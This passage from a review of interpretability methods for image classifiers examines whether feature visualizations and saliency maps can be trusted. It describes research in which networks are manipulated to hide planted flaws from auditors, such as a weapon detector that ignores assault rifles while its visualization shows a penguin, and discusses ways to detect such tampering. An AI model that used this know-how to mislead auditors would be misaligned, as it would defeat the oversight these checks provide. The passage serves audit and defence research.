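They also showed that such a change could hide a flaw planted in a model. They built a weapon detector that classified every photograph of an assault rifle as harmless. Before the manipulation, the visualization of the relevant feature showed a rifle, so an auditor who traced the detector's decisions to that feature could have found the flaw. Afterwards, the visualization showed a gentoo penguin. The feature still separated photographs of assault rifles from other photographs perfectly, and the detector still recognized 98.0% of other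 weapons, compared with 99.3% before.

### Natural exemplars can mislead too

A developer can influence which photographs activate a channel most strongly, even though the photographs come from an existing dataset. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, retrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, so that the top photographs changed across a whole layer. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another version, photographs of goldfish appeared among the top images of many unrelated channels.

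This deception is different because it changes the unit itself. A unit's response to photographs is part of its behavior on relevant data, so a developer cannot change the natural exemplars without changing that behavior. Only the network's predictions stay the same. The exemplars always show accurately how the unit responds to those photographs, but they may reveal little about its response to the thousands of others. In the goldfish version, the overall ordering of the photographs agreed fairly well with the original (an average of 0.65 on Kendall's measure, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the few that a person would look at had often changed completely.

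The synthetic pictures of these units hardly changed, so in some cases the feature visualization suggested cats while most of the top photographs showed goldfish. An auditor who looked at both would know that something was odd. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) removed this warning sign with a manipulation that changes both kinds of picture at once.

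### How to detect tampering

Bareeva and colleagues recommend checking a feature visualization against natural exemplars, the photographs that activate the feature most. Their manipulation tries to preserve how the network responds to photographs, so these should still show what the feature detects. For the rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 photographs were the same before and after the manipulation, and none showed a gentoo penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, and the top-ranked photograph was the only one that showed a Dalmatian. An auditor who saw a penguin in the feature visualization and rifles in the photographs would know not to trust the visualization.

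The check requires test photographs that include the concept in question. It can also raise false alarms, because people often struggle to relate the synthetic picture to the photographs even when nobody has manipulated the network. And it may fail against a manipulation that changes both.

Adding a little random noise to the weights neither reveals the manipulation nor removes it. Heo and colleagues tried this, hoping a manipulated network would be more sensitive to noise than an unmanipulated one, but its accuracy declined in much the same way and its saliency maps stayed misleading.

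Auditors could also make their method harder to anticipate. Geirhos and colleagues assume that the developer can change the network freely, while the visualization method stays fixed and the auditor does not choose its settings or starting image. Bareeva and colleagues assume that the developer knows what kind of noise the search starts from. An auditor who varied the settings and starting image might catch some manipulations, but neither study establishes how many, and Bareeva and colleagues' manipulation worked on several versions of the method.

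Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a suspicion directly on the model, which is more dependable than relying on the pictures. In the loan example, changing an applicant's gender while keeping income and taxes the same changes the score by 1.8, however the bank has manipulated the gradient. Showing the weapon detector photographs of assault rifles would immediately expose its flaw. But the auditor has to think of testing rifles, and people use feature visualizations partly to find problems they have not thought of.

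### Third-party audits

Geirhos and colleagues write that the scenario "may rarely be plausible" and that they don't know whether it could become realistic. They say they built the networks mainly as a proof of concept before examining ordinary ones. Still, they conclude that feature visualizations are not a reliable tool for audits by a regulator or other third party that did not train the model.

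The two statements are compatible, because the likelihood of tampering matters less in an audit than in research. A scientist studying a network they trained has no reason to suspect a hidden mechanism. An audit is partly meant to find problems the developer would rather hide, so its evidence has to be reliable even if the developer is trying to mislead. Heo and colleagues describe a developer who finds that an income-prediction model relies on race and sex. Retraining the model so that its saliency map no longer highlights these features may be less work than removing the bias, and a regulator without the original model would have nothing to compare the new map with.

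Researchers carried out all the manipulations described here to demonstrate a weakness. A dishonest developer has simpler options, such as giving the auditor a different model from the one customers use. Preventing this depends on how the audit is set up. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) reviews several approaches. Auditors who already know some of the correct answers can detect manipulation if the developer does not know exactly what they know. Cryptographic proofs can let an outsider verify claims about a model without seeing the model or its data. Other methods rely on secure hardware. The paper also proposes a method of its own, which hides the auditor's questions from the developer. Much of this work aims to check whether a model treats groups of people fairly, which an auditor can measure from the model's answers. It could help ensure that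 the auditor is examining the right model, but a saliency map or feature visualization of that model could still be misleading.

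## Whether feature visualizations explain ordinary networks

Few developers set out to deceive anyone, so it matters more often whether feature visualizations are right about an unaltered network. After building networks that process photographs and feature visualizations along different routes, Geirhos and colleagues looked for the same split in an ordinary network. They also proved theorems about how much feature visualizations could reveal even under ideal conditions.

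### Comparing activations layer by layer

The experiment used visualizations of units in the last layer of an unmodified Inception-V1. Each unit gives the score for one class, so it is clear what its visualization should show. If the "crocodile" visualization activates the crocodile unit for the same reasons that a photograph of a crocodile does, the two images should activate many of the same units in earlier layers.

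To check this, the researchers recorded all the activations in a layer for each image and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. A raw correlation is hard to judge, because any two images have some activity in common. They therefore rescaled it in each layer, using photographs as the standard:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

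Here $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between a class's visualizations and photographs of that class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average for two photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ is the average for photographs of different classes. For crocodiles, a score of 1 means the visualizations are as similar to crocodile photographs as those photographs are to each other, and a score of 0 means they are only as similar as photographs of other classes are. If the three correlations were 0.31, 0.40 and 0.30, the score would be 0.1.

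Comparing every pair of photographs in ImageNet's validation set across the network's 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers chose ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the score stayed near 0. In many of these layers, photographs of crocodiles were no more similar to the crocodile visualizations than to photographs of flowers, dogs or pizza. The score rose in the last third, but some rise is expected because the search optimizes the image for the crocodile unit, and the layers just below feed directly into that unit. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers can arise by different routes, so the rise does not show that the network processes visualizations and photographs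 alike. They conclude that the result casts doubt on whether feature visualizations can explain how standard networks process photographs.

### What a low score means

A score of 0 means that the visualization's activations are no more similar to those of crocodile photographs than a pizza photograph's are, though they may still be similar. In the earliest layers, such a score is weak evidence against the visualization, because units there respond to edges and colors, which crocodiles share with pizzas. Even two crocodile photographs may be hardly more alike in these layers than photographs of different things. The denominator of the score is then tiny, so small chance differences can change the score a lot. Geirhos and colleagues dropped layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01 and averaged the curve over seven neighboring layers, which reduces the noise but does not make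 the earliest layers informative. The low scores in the middle of the network are stronger evidence, because units there respond to textures and parts of objects.

The measure also depends on where things are in the image. The largest layer has 802,816 activations, which is 64 channels at each of 112 by 112 positions, and the correlation compares them position by position. A crocodile's eye in the corner does not match a crocodile's eye in the center. This affects pairs of photographs too, but photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, while visualizations often repeat a pattern across the image. Part of the gap may therefore reflect layout rather than content. The two other similarity measures the researchers computed also compare activations position by position. Averaging each channel over the image first would help separate the two explanations.

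A more basic objection is that a picture can differ from photographs in its fine detail and still show the right feature. A line drawing of a crocodile has none of a photograph's shading or texture, but it still shows a crocodile. Some class visualizations seem to be recognizable in this way. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) made them for three standard ImageNet classifiers and found them easy to interpret as the class in question. However, the study picked common, easily recognizable classes, and people find a class easier to see when they already know which one it is.

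Geirhos and colleagues ran a control after a reviewer asked whether visualizations get low scores simply because they are unlike the images the network was trained on. They recomputed the two baselines with photographs from two other collections, ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are roughly 10% to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only things that are not ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than ImageNet photographs were to the visualizations, except in the last few layers. The researchers infer that an ordinary shift in the type of image cannot by itself explain the low scores. They write that either unfamiliarity plays no role or visualizations are even further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

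The control does not fully answer the objection. It compares unfamiliar photographs with one another, whereas the original check compares an unfamiliar kind of picture with familiar photographs. Two photographs of the same unfamiliar animal would produce similar activations, and both collections share the lighting and texture of photographs. A better control would compare drawings or paintings of crocodiles with photographs of crocodiles. If those also scored near 0 through most of the network, a visualization could score low and still show the right thing.

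Geirhos and colleagues say that passing their check is necessary but not sufficient for a visualization to be reliable. They give the example of a hypothetical network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass but its visualization shows a realistic cow in a meadow, the visualization would pass the check and still mislead the viewer.

The same example makes it doubtful that passing is necessary. An accurate picture of that unit would show only grass, perhaps filling the whole image, and would resemble photographs of cows less than the misleading one does. The main argument for activation maximization was that it leaves out whatever merely accompanies the cause of a unit's response. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) and *Sparks of Explainability* both acknowledge that a visualization may have to look unlike natural images to reveal a spurious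 feature.

How much the low scores matter therefore depends on what the picture is for. It can still help show which patterns raise the crocodile score. But it is a poor guide to how the layers between the pixels and "crocodile" process a photograph, so it is less useful for tracing how the network reaches that answer. This is a problem for the plan to explain networks circuit by circuit, which depends on those layers.

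### Evidence from other networks

The original check covers one network, one visualization method and only units in the last layer, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results. *Feature Accentuation* repeated the comparison using ordinary correlation, averaged over all layers, and conventional visualizations again scored poorly. The study also tested images made by starting from a photograph and penalizing changes to its activations in one layer. These were at least as similar to photographs of the class as the photographs were to one another. Without the penalty, images that started as photographs still moved away from natural activations, so starting the search from random noise doesn't fully explain the low scores.

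The high scores also show a limit of the check. A method that explicitly keeps activations close to those of a photograph will do well on a test of that similarity, whether or not the result helps a person understand the unit.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) plotted activations for five dog breeds from ResNet-50's penultimate layer, just before the class scores. Their two-dimensional map places images with similar activations close together. Photographs formed a separate cluster for each breed, but the visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method all fell on a single point, away from every photograph. Maps of this kind distort distances, so the plot is only suggestive.

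The researchers also gave the visualizations back to the networks they came from and checked how often each network chose the intended class.

| Network | Visualizations classified as the intended class |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% |

This can happen even though the search is designed to maximize that class's score, because nothing in the objective keeps the other scores down. An image can raise the score for "beagle" and raise another score even more. Such an image shows something that activates the beagle unit, but not what leads the network to classify an image as a beagle. Görgün and colleagues were comparing the older method with their own and had little reason to tune the older one carefully, so better settings might raise these figures. Still, the results make it unlikely that the problem is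 limited to Inception-V1.

Feature visualization gave a more favorable result on TRIBE v2, a model that predicts human brain activity, including activity in the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimized an image for the predicted response of this region and recovered its selectivity for faces. The predicted response to the image was about four times as high as the response to a photograph of a face. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. A visualization can therefore indicate the right category even when it produces a far higher response than any natural image would. But the researchers already knew what this region responds to, and people lack that knowledge for most units they want to understand.

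### Channels that no photograph activates

A feature visualization can also look informative when the unit does nothing. Geirhos and colleagues searched ordinary networks for silent units, which stay at zero for every photograph in ImageNet's training set. In the three ResNets they examined, 2.3% to 4.4% of individual neurons were silent. In ResNet-50, 156 whole channels (0.69%) were also silent.

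They then visualized five silent and five active channels from the same layer and found no obvious difference between the two sets. The silent channels contribute nothing when the network classifies these photographs, but a person who saw only the visualizations would conclude that all ten channels detect something. The researchers suggest that silent units might help to explain the low similarity scores. But they measured those scores in Inception-V1, where silent units can hardly be the explanation because they found only 11 silent neurons and no silent channels.

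They connect the finding to a 1988 model of vision by the neuroscientists Lehky and Sejnowski. Some units in that model detected whether a shaded surface was convex or concave, as their outgoing connections revealed, although their inputs made them look like edge detectors. Activation maximization likewise depends only on the part of the network that leads to a unit, so it can suggest what excites the unit but not how later layers use its output.

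### How much the extremes of a function reveal

Even if a network processed visualizations exactly as it processes photographs, each visualization would still be only one of many possible images. Geirhos and colleagues asked what anyone could infer from that one image about how the unit responds to others.

They treat an image as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit as a function $f$ that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualization method, which finds the images with the very lowest and highest activations and also reports those activations:

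$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max})$$

Real searches usually find only a local maximum, so users get less than this in practice. A decoder $D$ is any rule that predicts the activation for every possible image from these four pieces of information. It could be a formula, a program or a person looking at the two pictures.

One decoder always predicts the value halfway between the lowest and highest activations. Since no activation lies outside that range, the error is never more than half of it:

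$$\left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\min} + f_{\max}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

This is Proposition 1. The decoder doesn't use the pictures, so it is the baseline that a decoder using them would have to beat.

According to Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better for neural networks, or for several much simpler classes of function. For any decoder and any unit $f$ in the class, there is another unit $f'$ in the same class that has the same extremes, and for which the decoder is wrong somewhere by at least half the range:

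$$\max_x \big| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \big| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

An image with a single pixel is enough to see why. Consider two units, each built with one ReLU:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x)$$

Both have an activation of 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one. In between, the first stays at 0 until the pixel is medium gray and then climbs to 1, while the second climbs to 1 by medium gray and stays there. For a medium gray pixel, their activations are 0 and 1. The decoder receives the same information about both units, so it has to make the same prediction for both. If it predicts 0.3, it is off by 0.3 for one unit and by 0.7 for the other, and it can do no better than 0.5. (Each unit reaches one of its extremes over a whole range of grays. Tilting the flat part slightly removes these ties and barely changes the numbers.)

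Theorem 2 covers the easier question of whether an image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value. This resembles the task in the user studies, where people chose between a strongly and a weakly activating photograph. For medium gray, the activation is closer to the highest value in one of the two one-pixel units and closer to the lowest in the other, so any decoder is wrong about one of them. The theorem extends this to every unit whose activation is not constant.

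Geirhos and colleagues worked through ten assumptions that a user might be able to make about a unit.

| What the user knows about the unit | Can a decoder predict its activation, even approximately? | Can it tell whether the activation is closer to the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some set of data best | No | No |
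| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic, so raising pixel values never changes the activation in both directions | No | No |
| It is convex, so its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
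| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no decoder can guarantee a right answer, though a decoder may still give one. For convex functions, the unavoidable error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

### Why even a weighted sum is unrecoverable

The most striking entry concerns linear functions with several inputs, since nothing in a neural network is simpler than a weighted sum. Take an image with two pixels and the unit

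$$f(x_1, x_2) = a\,x_1 + (1 - a)\,x_2,$$

where $a$ is either 0.9 or 0.1. In both cases the activation is lowest, at 0, when both pixels are black, and highest, at 1, when both are white. The two units therefore have identical visualizations. Now make the first pixel white and the second black. The activation is 0.9 for one unit and 0.1 for the other. Any prediction is off by at least 0.4 for one of them, and nobody can tell from the visualizations whether this image excites the unit strongly or weakly.

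The pictures show that both weights are positive, but not how large each one is. The same is true of any weighted sum, because maximizing it means setting every pixel value with a positive weight as high as possible and every one with a negative weight as low as possible, however small the weight. The gap between the highest and lowest activations gives only the total size of all the weights. With a single input, that total is the size of its weight, so the unit can be recovered exactly. But a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the total gives very little information about how the weights are divided among them.

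Geirhos and colleagues use a different pair of functions in their proof, $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$. Both are lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. They also state that a minimum at (0, 0) is enough to identify the function, which the example with $a$ contradicts. The theorem still holds because it doesn't cover that case. The only effect of the mistake is that they undercount the unrecoverable functions.

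Limiting a unit's slope can help the decoder recover it. Suppose a one-pixel unit rises from 0 at black to 1 at white. If its slope can never exceed 1, it has to rise in a straight line, and the decoder can recover it completely. If the limit is 2, both of the one-ReLU units above are possible again. Networks trained to withstand adversarial examples tend to have gentler slopes, so the theory fits the earlier finding that people did better with visualizations of a ResNet-50 trained this way than with those of an ordinary one.

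The researchers also tested whether simpler units are easier for people to understand, using 84 units of Inception-V1 with human accuracy scores from earlier experiments. They started from photographs that activate a unit strongly, ran activation maximization, and measured the angle by which the gradient turned from one step to the next. In a linear unit, the gradient would not turn at all. Units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search were easier for people to understand, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and accuracy. Over all 512 steps, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and was no longer significant. Another measure of how far the search strayed from a straight line was not correlated with accuracy (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call this very preliminary evidence, which is fair because only one of several analyses supports the prediction.

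### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern guarantees that must hold for every possible image, not just photographs. A decoder that correctly predicted a unit's response to every photograph would still fail if it were badly wrong about one pattern of static. This standard is too strict for someone who wants to know how a classifier handles photographs.

The other unit $f'$, which has the same visualizations but behaves differently, also only has to exist somewhere in the class. Geirhos and colleagues include a class of trained networks, but they define it as the networks that best fit some set of data, which could be data that nobody would ever collect. Training on photographs might rarely or never produce the units that would fool a decoder. The researchers acknowledge this and leave the question open, since answering it would require knowing which functions training on realistic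 data tends to produce. But they point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, the kind that training could easily produce. The two-pixel example supports this, because an ordinary network is full of weighted sums with unequal weights.

Regularizers also complicate the picture. The theorems assume pure maximization, while practical methods penalize some images. In the two-pixel example, subtracting half the sum of the squared pixel values, a penalty like the one that Simonyan and colleagues used, gives the objective

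$$a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_1^2 + x_2^2\big),$$

which is highest at $x_1 = a$ and $x_2 = 1 - a$. The two units now have different pictures, and a user who knows the penalty can read the weights directly from the pixels. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularization could make linear units predictable in this way. It would not rescue the method for deep networks in general, because two units can behave identically around the penalized maximum and differently elsewhere.

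Geirhos and colleagues argue that their results extend to many variants of the method, including showing several local maxima or the photographs that activate a unit most. Two units can share their top ten images and still respond very differently to other images, even similar ones. The theorems therefore do not explain why such photographs helped people more than synthetic images did, since neither kind of image is guaranteed to show how a unit responds to other images. The reason must lie in how real networks and real people behave, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest the result of their similarity check as one possible explanation.

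In the user studies, people who saw only feature visualizations did better than chance, which Geirhos and colleagues argue is consistent with Theorem 2. For every unit that a person predicts correctly, there is another with the same visualizations that the person would get wrong, and nobody can currently tell in advance which one they are looking at. Geirhos and colleagues add that the task was easier than the one in the theorem because it used photographs from the two extremes of a unit's activations.

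This answer removes the contradiction, but it also shows that the theorem implies little about real networks, since the units that would fool people may exist only in theory. If people beat chance on randomly chosen units of a real network, then units that behave as people guess must be fairly common there. Experiments are needed to measure how common. Those done so far suggest that such units are less common than the best scores imply, because accuracy with feature visualizations fell almost to chance when the photographs were only slightly less extreme.

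Whether a visualization explains a unit also depends on what it means to understand one. Geirhos and colleagues take it to mean predicting the unit's activation for any image, and they justify this by quoting ambitious claims from the literature, such as that feature visualization shows what a model is really looking for. They concede that others may mean something weaker. A visualization does establish with certainty that this particular image excites the unit. Like the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues on saliency methods, the results rule out general conclusions from a summary that fits many different functions, but they don't show that the summary is useless.

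### Forming hypotheses and testing them

Geirhos and colleagues stress that they do not consider feature visualization a dead end. In the long run, they hope for networks with built-in structure that would make the visualizations reliable. In a conference poster on the work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using feature visualization on existing networks to explore and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

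A misleading picture does less harm when researchers are looking for ideas than when they are deciding whether an idea is true. In exploratory work, it wastes only the time it takes to test a wrong guess. In confirmatory work, the picture is the evidence, so a misleading one leads directly to a false conclusion. The similarity check, the silent channels and the theorems all give reasons why a picture might mislead, but it can still suggest something worth testing.

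Görgün and colleagues, for example, visualized the channels most relevant to the class "pineapple" and saw what looked like groups of fruit. Many of the training photographs for that class show such groups, so the researchers took this as a sign of overfitting. This hypothesis is useful because few people would have thought to ask whether a pineapple detector depends on other fruit. To confirm it, one would check whether the network's "pineapple" score falls for photographs of single pineapples and stays high for fruit bowls without a pineapple.

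*Feature Accentuation* similarly used its pictures to investigate a network's mistakes, including its classification of a photograph of a barber shop as a truck. When the researchers altered the photograph to raise the score for "truck", the changes suggested that the network had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. Covering the curtain in the original photograph and checking whether the truck score drops would test this explanation without relying on a synthetic image.

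Feature visualizations are least useful for suggesting what a unit does not respond to. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) points out that the most exciting images are only a few of the vast number that activate a unit strongly. Its method therefore searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while keeping the unit active. These images varied in brightness and contrast, in texture, or in the pose of the object, depending on the layer in which the study measured the difference. A user who sees one visualization of a dog facing left cannot tell from it whether the unit also responds to dogs facing right, but can test this by showing the unit images of them.

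## Improved visualizations, natural exemplars and sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers have responded to these failures by changing how they optimize the pictures, how they train the network, which part of it they visualize, and what evidence they show for an explanation. Most of the recent work on image models relies on natural exemplars, which beat synthetic images in the user studies.

### Fixing the frequencies of a feature visualization

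Olah and colleagues' method often produces illegible pictures for large modern networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) traced this to fine, rapidly alternating patterns that resemble static. Their visualizations of all the ImageNet classes of a vision transformer contained far more of these patterns than photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG, and adding more random transformations did not remove it.

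Their method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves of brightness, from broad gradations to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is the strength of its contrast, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. People recognize objects mainly from the phases, because an edge appears where the bands of many waves line up. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over real photographs and searches only over the phases:

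$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ converts an image into its waves, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ does the reverse, and $r$ and $\varphi$ are the waves' magnitudes and phases. As before, $a$ is the unit's activation and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The search can no longer produce static, because static requires strong fine waves. The method needs no penalty term and only two transformations, random cropping and added noise.

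MACO's constraint is still a regularizer, and the natural balance of coarse and fine detail in its images comes from photographs rather than the network. If a unit responds most to fine stripes across the whole image, MACO cannot show this, because the image would need much more of one spatial frequency than photographs contain on average.

Fel and colleagues made 500 class visualizations for each of three networks and gave them to six other classifiers. The table shows the range of accuracy across those six.

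| Network visualized | Olah and colleagues' method | MACO |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 25–61% | 64–96% |
| ViT | 25–62% | 48–84% |
| ResNetV2 | 20–64% | 82–97% |

MACO's images were also closer to photographs of the class in the networks' intermediate layers, where Geirhos and colleagues had found that the older images did not resemble photographs well. But the test with other classifiers favors images of features that all classifiers use. If one network recognized a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it, a picture of fingers would accurately show what that network uses but would probably fail the test.

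In the 174-person experiment that *Sparks of Explainability* also reports, participants saw two photographs, each partly covered by a square, and predicted which would activate a unit more. In a pilot, people who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. In the main experiment, MACO multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.5 compared with no visualizations, and by about 1.9 compared with the older method. Multiplying the odds by 2.5 would, for example, raise accuracy from 60% to 79%. Fading out the parts of the image that mattered least during optimization did not help further.

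This improves on the older method, which did not help significantly. However, every unit stood for an ImageNet class, such as "broccoli" or "cowboy boot". A participant who recognized the broccoli in the visualization only had to choose the photograph showing more broccoli. Units in the middle of a network often have no such obvious name. The experiment also did not include natural exemplars, so it is unknown whether MACO closes the gap with photographs. Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network well.

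### Training networks for steadier saliency maps

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* changes the network instead of the picture, to address the instability that lets tiny changes to a photograph alter its map. The study first analyzes a network with one layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function. The gradient map is $M(x) = H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and for two nearby images

$$\lVert M(x') - M(x) \rVert \le \max_z |H''(z)| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert.$$

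The map is therefore stable if $H''$ and the weights are small. For a softplus, the maximum of $H''$ is $\beta/4$, which fits Dombrowski and colleagues' finding that lowering $\beta$ makes maps harder to manipulate.

The study combines adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it, with a blurring step near the input. This step blurs each channel, mixes the blurred channels using learned weights, and adds the result to the original channels. On three datasets of clothing and everyday objects, adversarial training by itself concentrated the maps on fewer pixels. Its known side effect is that the maps change more relative to changes in the network's output. Blurring reduced this effect, but in the main comparison ordinary training still produced the smallest relative changes on all three datasets.

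The 65 students who rated the maps preferred those from the blurred networks. On a scale of 1 to 5, these maps scored 3.3 for sufficient information and 3.1 for trust in the classification, compared with 2.1 and 2.0 for maps from ordinary networks. Yet the blurred networks made about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images from the two datasets the students saw, with about 80% accuracy compared with about 90% for the ordinary ones. The blurred networks did better against attacks, with 54% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images compared with 5% for the ordinary network.

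### Why one unit responds to several things

Better visualizations of a unit are of limited use if the unit does not represent one thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, describes single neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they seem to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across many neurons. This works as long as only a few features are present at a time.

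Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three features, with these directions:

$$\text{cat} = (1,\, 0), \qquad \text{car} = (0,\, 1), \qquad \text{text} = (0.6,\, 0.8).$$

The first neuron responds to cats and text, and the second to cars and text, so a picture of either neuron would be confusing. If the activations are (0.6, 0.8), the image might contain text at strength 1, or a cat at strength 0.6 and a car at strength 0.8. The text explanation uses fewer features and is right if cats and cars rarely appear together.

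A sparse autoencoder looks for explanations of this kind without knowing the directions in advance. It is a small network that turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

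The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. In the example, the penalty is $\lambda$ for text alone and $1.4\lambda$ for a cat and a car. A common variant, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and researchers can visualize these features instead of individual neurons.

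*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested whether visualizations of sparse-autoencoder features are easier to interpret than those of neurons. Raters saw both kinds without knowing which were which, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features higher than neurons in every layer. As in the saliency studies, a high rating doesn't show that people could predict what activates a feature. Colin and colleagues' 2026 clicking task tested that more directly.

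### How researchers display the features

Any method for visualizing a unit also works for a feature, because the feature's strength is a single number computed from the image. Most vision researchers visualize features with natural exemplars. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses them to compare CLIP's own units, which respond to a mixture of things, with features for blond hair, land or water backgrounds, and images containing text. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) shows a feature whose top images include several species of gull. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lets a user select patches of an image and retrieves examples with similar features.

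*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that many studies show only the image that most activates a feature. It also shows the patch where the feature is strongest and the class that activates it most, and finds that this makes features considerably easier to interpret. Early features that seem meaningless in whole photographs often make sense when viewed in individual patches. One, for example, responds to L-shaped corners only when they fit inside a single patch.

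Some researchers still make synthetic images. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) applied activation maximization to a feature for golf balls and got images of round, dimpled objects. He also made a saliency map for each feature and checked some features against the photographs that activated them most. Fel and colleagues used MACO to visualize directions found by another method of decomposing activations, and showed the images beside patches of photographs. They hoped that two views of a direction would reduce confirmation bias.

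Natural exemplars have the same weakness for features as for units: they show everything that accompanies the cause of an activation. This weakness also affects the monosemanticity score, a common automatic measure described in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). The score is high when the images that strongly activate a feature are similar to one another. Photographs of dogs on grass would therefore score well whether the feature responds to the dogs or the grass. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes changing a feature's strength inside the vision model and having a language model describe the effect, instead of relying on the images that activate the feature most.

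### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

Marking the patch where a feature is strongest doesn't always show what activated it, because each patch in a vision transformer also receives information from all the others. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature they call "despair". In one image it was strongest at a patch of bare floor, but the feature was responding to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

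The CaFE method makes a saliency map for a feature's activation at the patch where it fires, instead of for a class score. The map shows which patches of the original image contributed to that activation. The best-performing version uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers.

Han and colleagues checked the maps with an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches of the photograph in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's strength recovered. Suppose an image has four patches. If adding them in one order restores 50%, 90%, 100% and 100% of the feature's strength, the average is 85%. If another order restores 10%, 20%, 60% and 100%, the average is 47.5%, so the first ranking is better at finding the patches the feature depends on.

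In the layers tested, CaFE's rankings recovered the features faster than rankings based on where the feature fired. This is more direct evidence than a plausible-looking map, although the test used mostly blank images, which are unlike anything the network normally processes. The maps might also inherit faults from the saliency method, since Sixt and colleagues found that some forms of relevance propagation ignore the later layers.

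For most features, the patch where a feature fires seems to be a reasonable guide to its cause. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those that fired away from their causes. They found few before the ninth layer, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. These features tended to be abstract, such as "three" or "knight in armour". A user can't tell which features have misleading locations without testing them.

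### Randomizing the network

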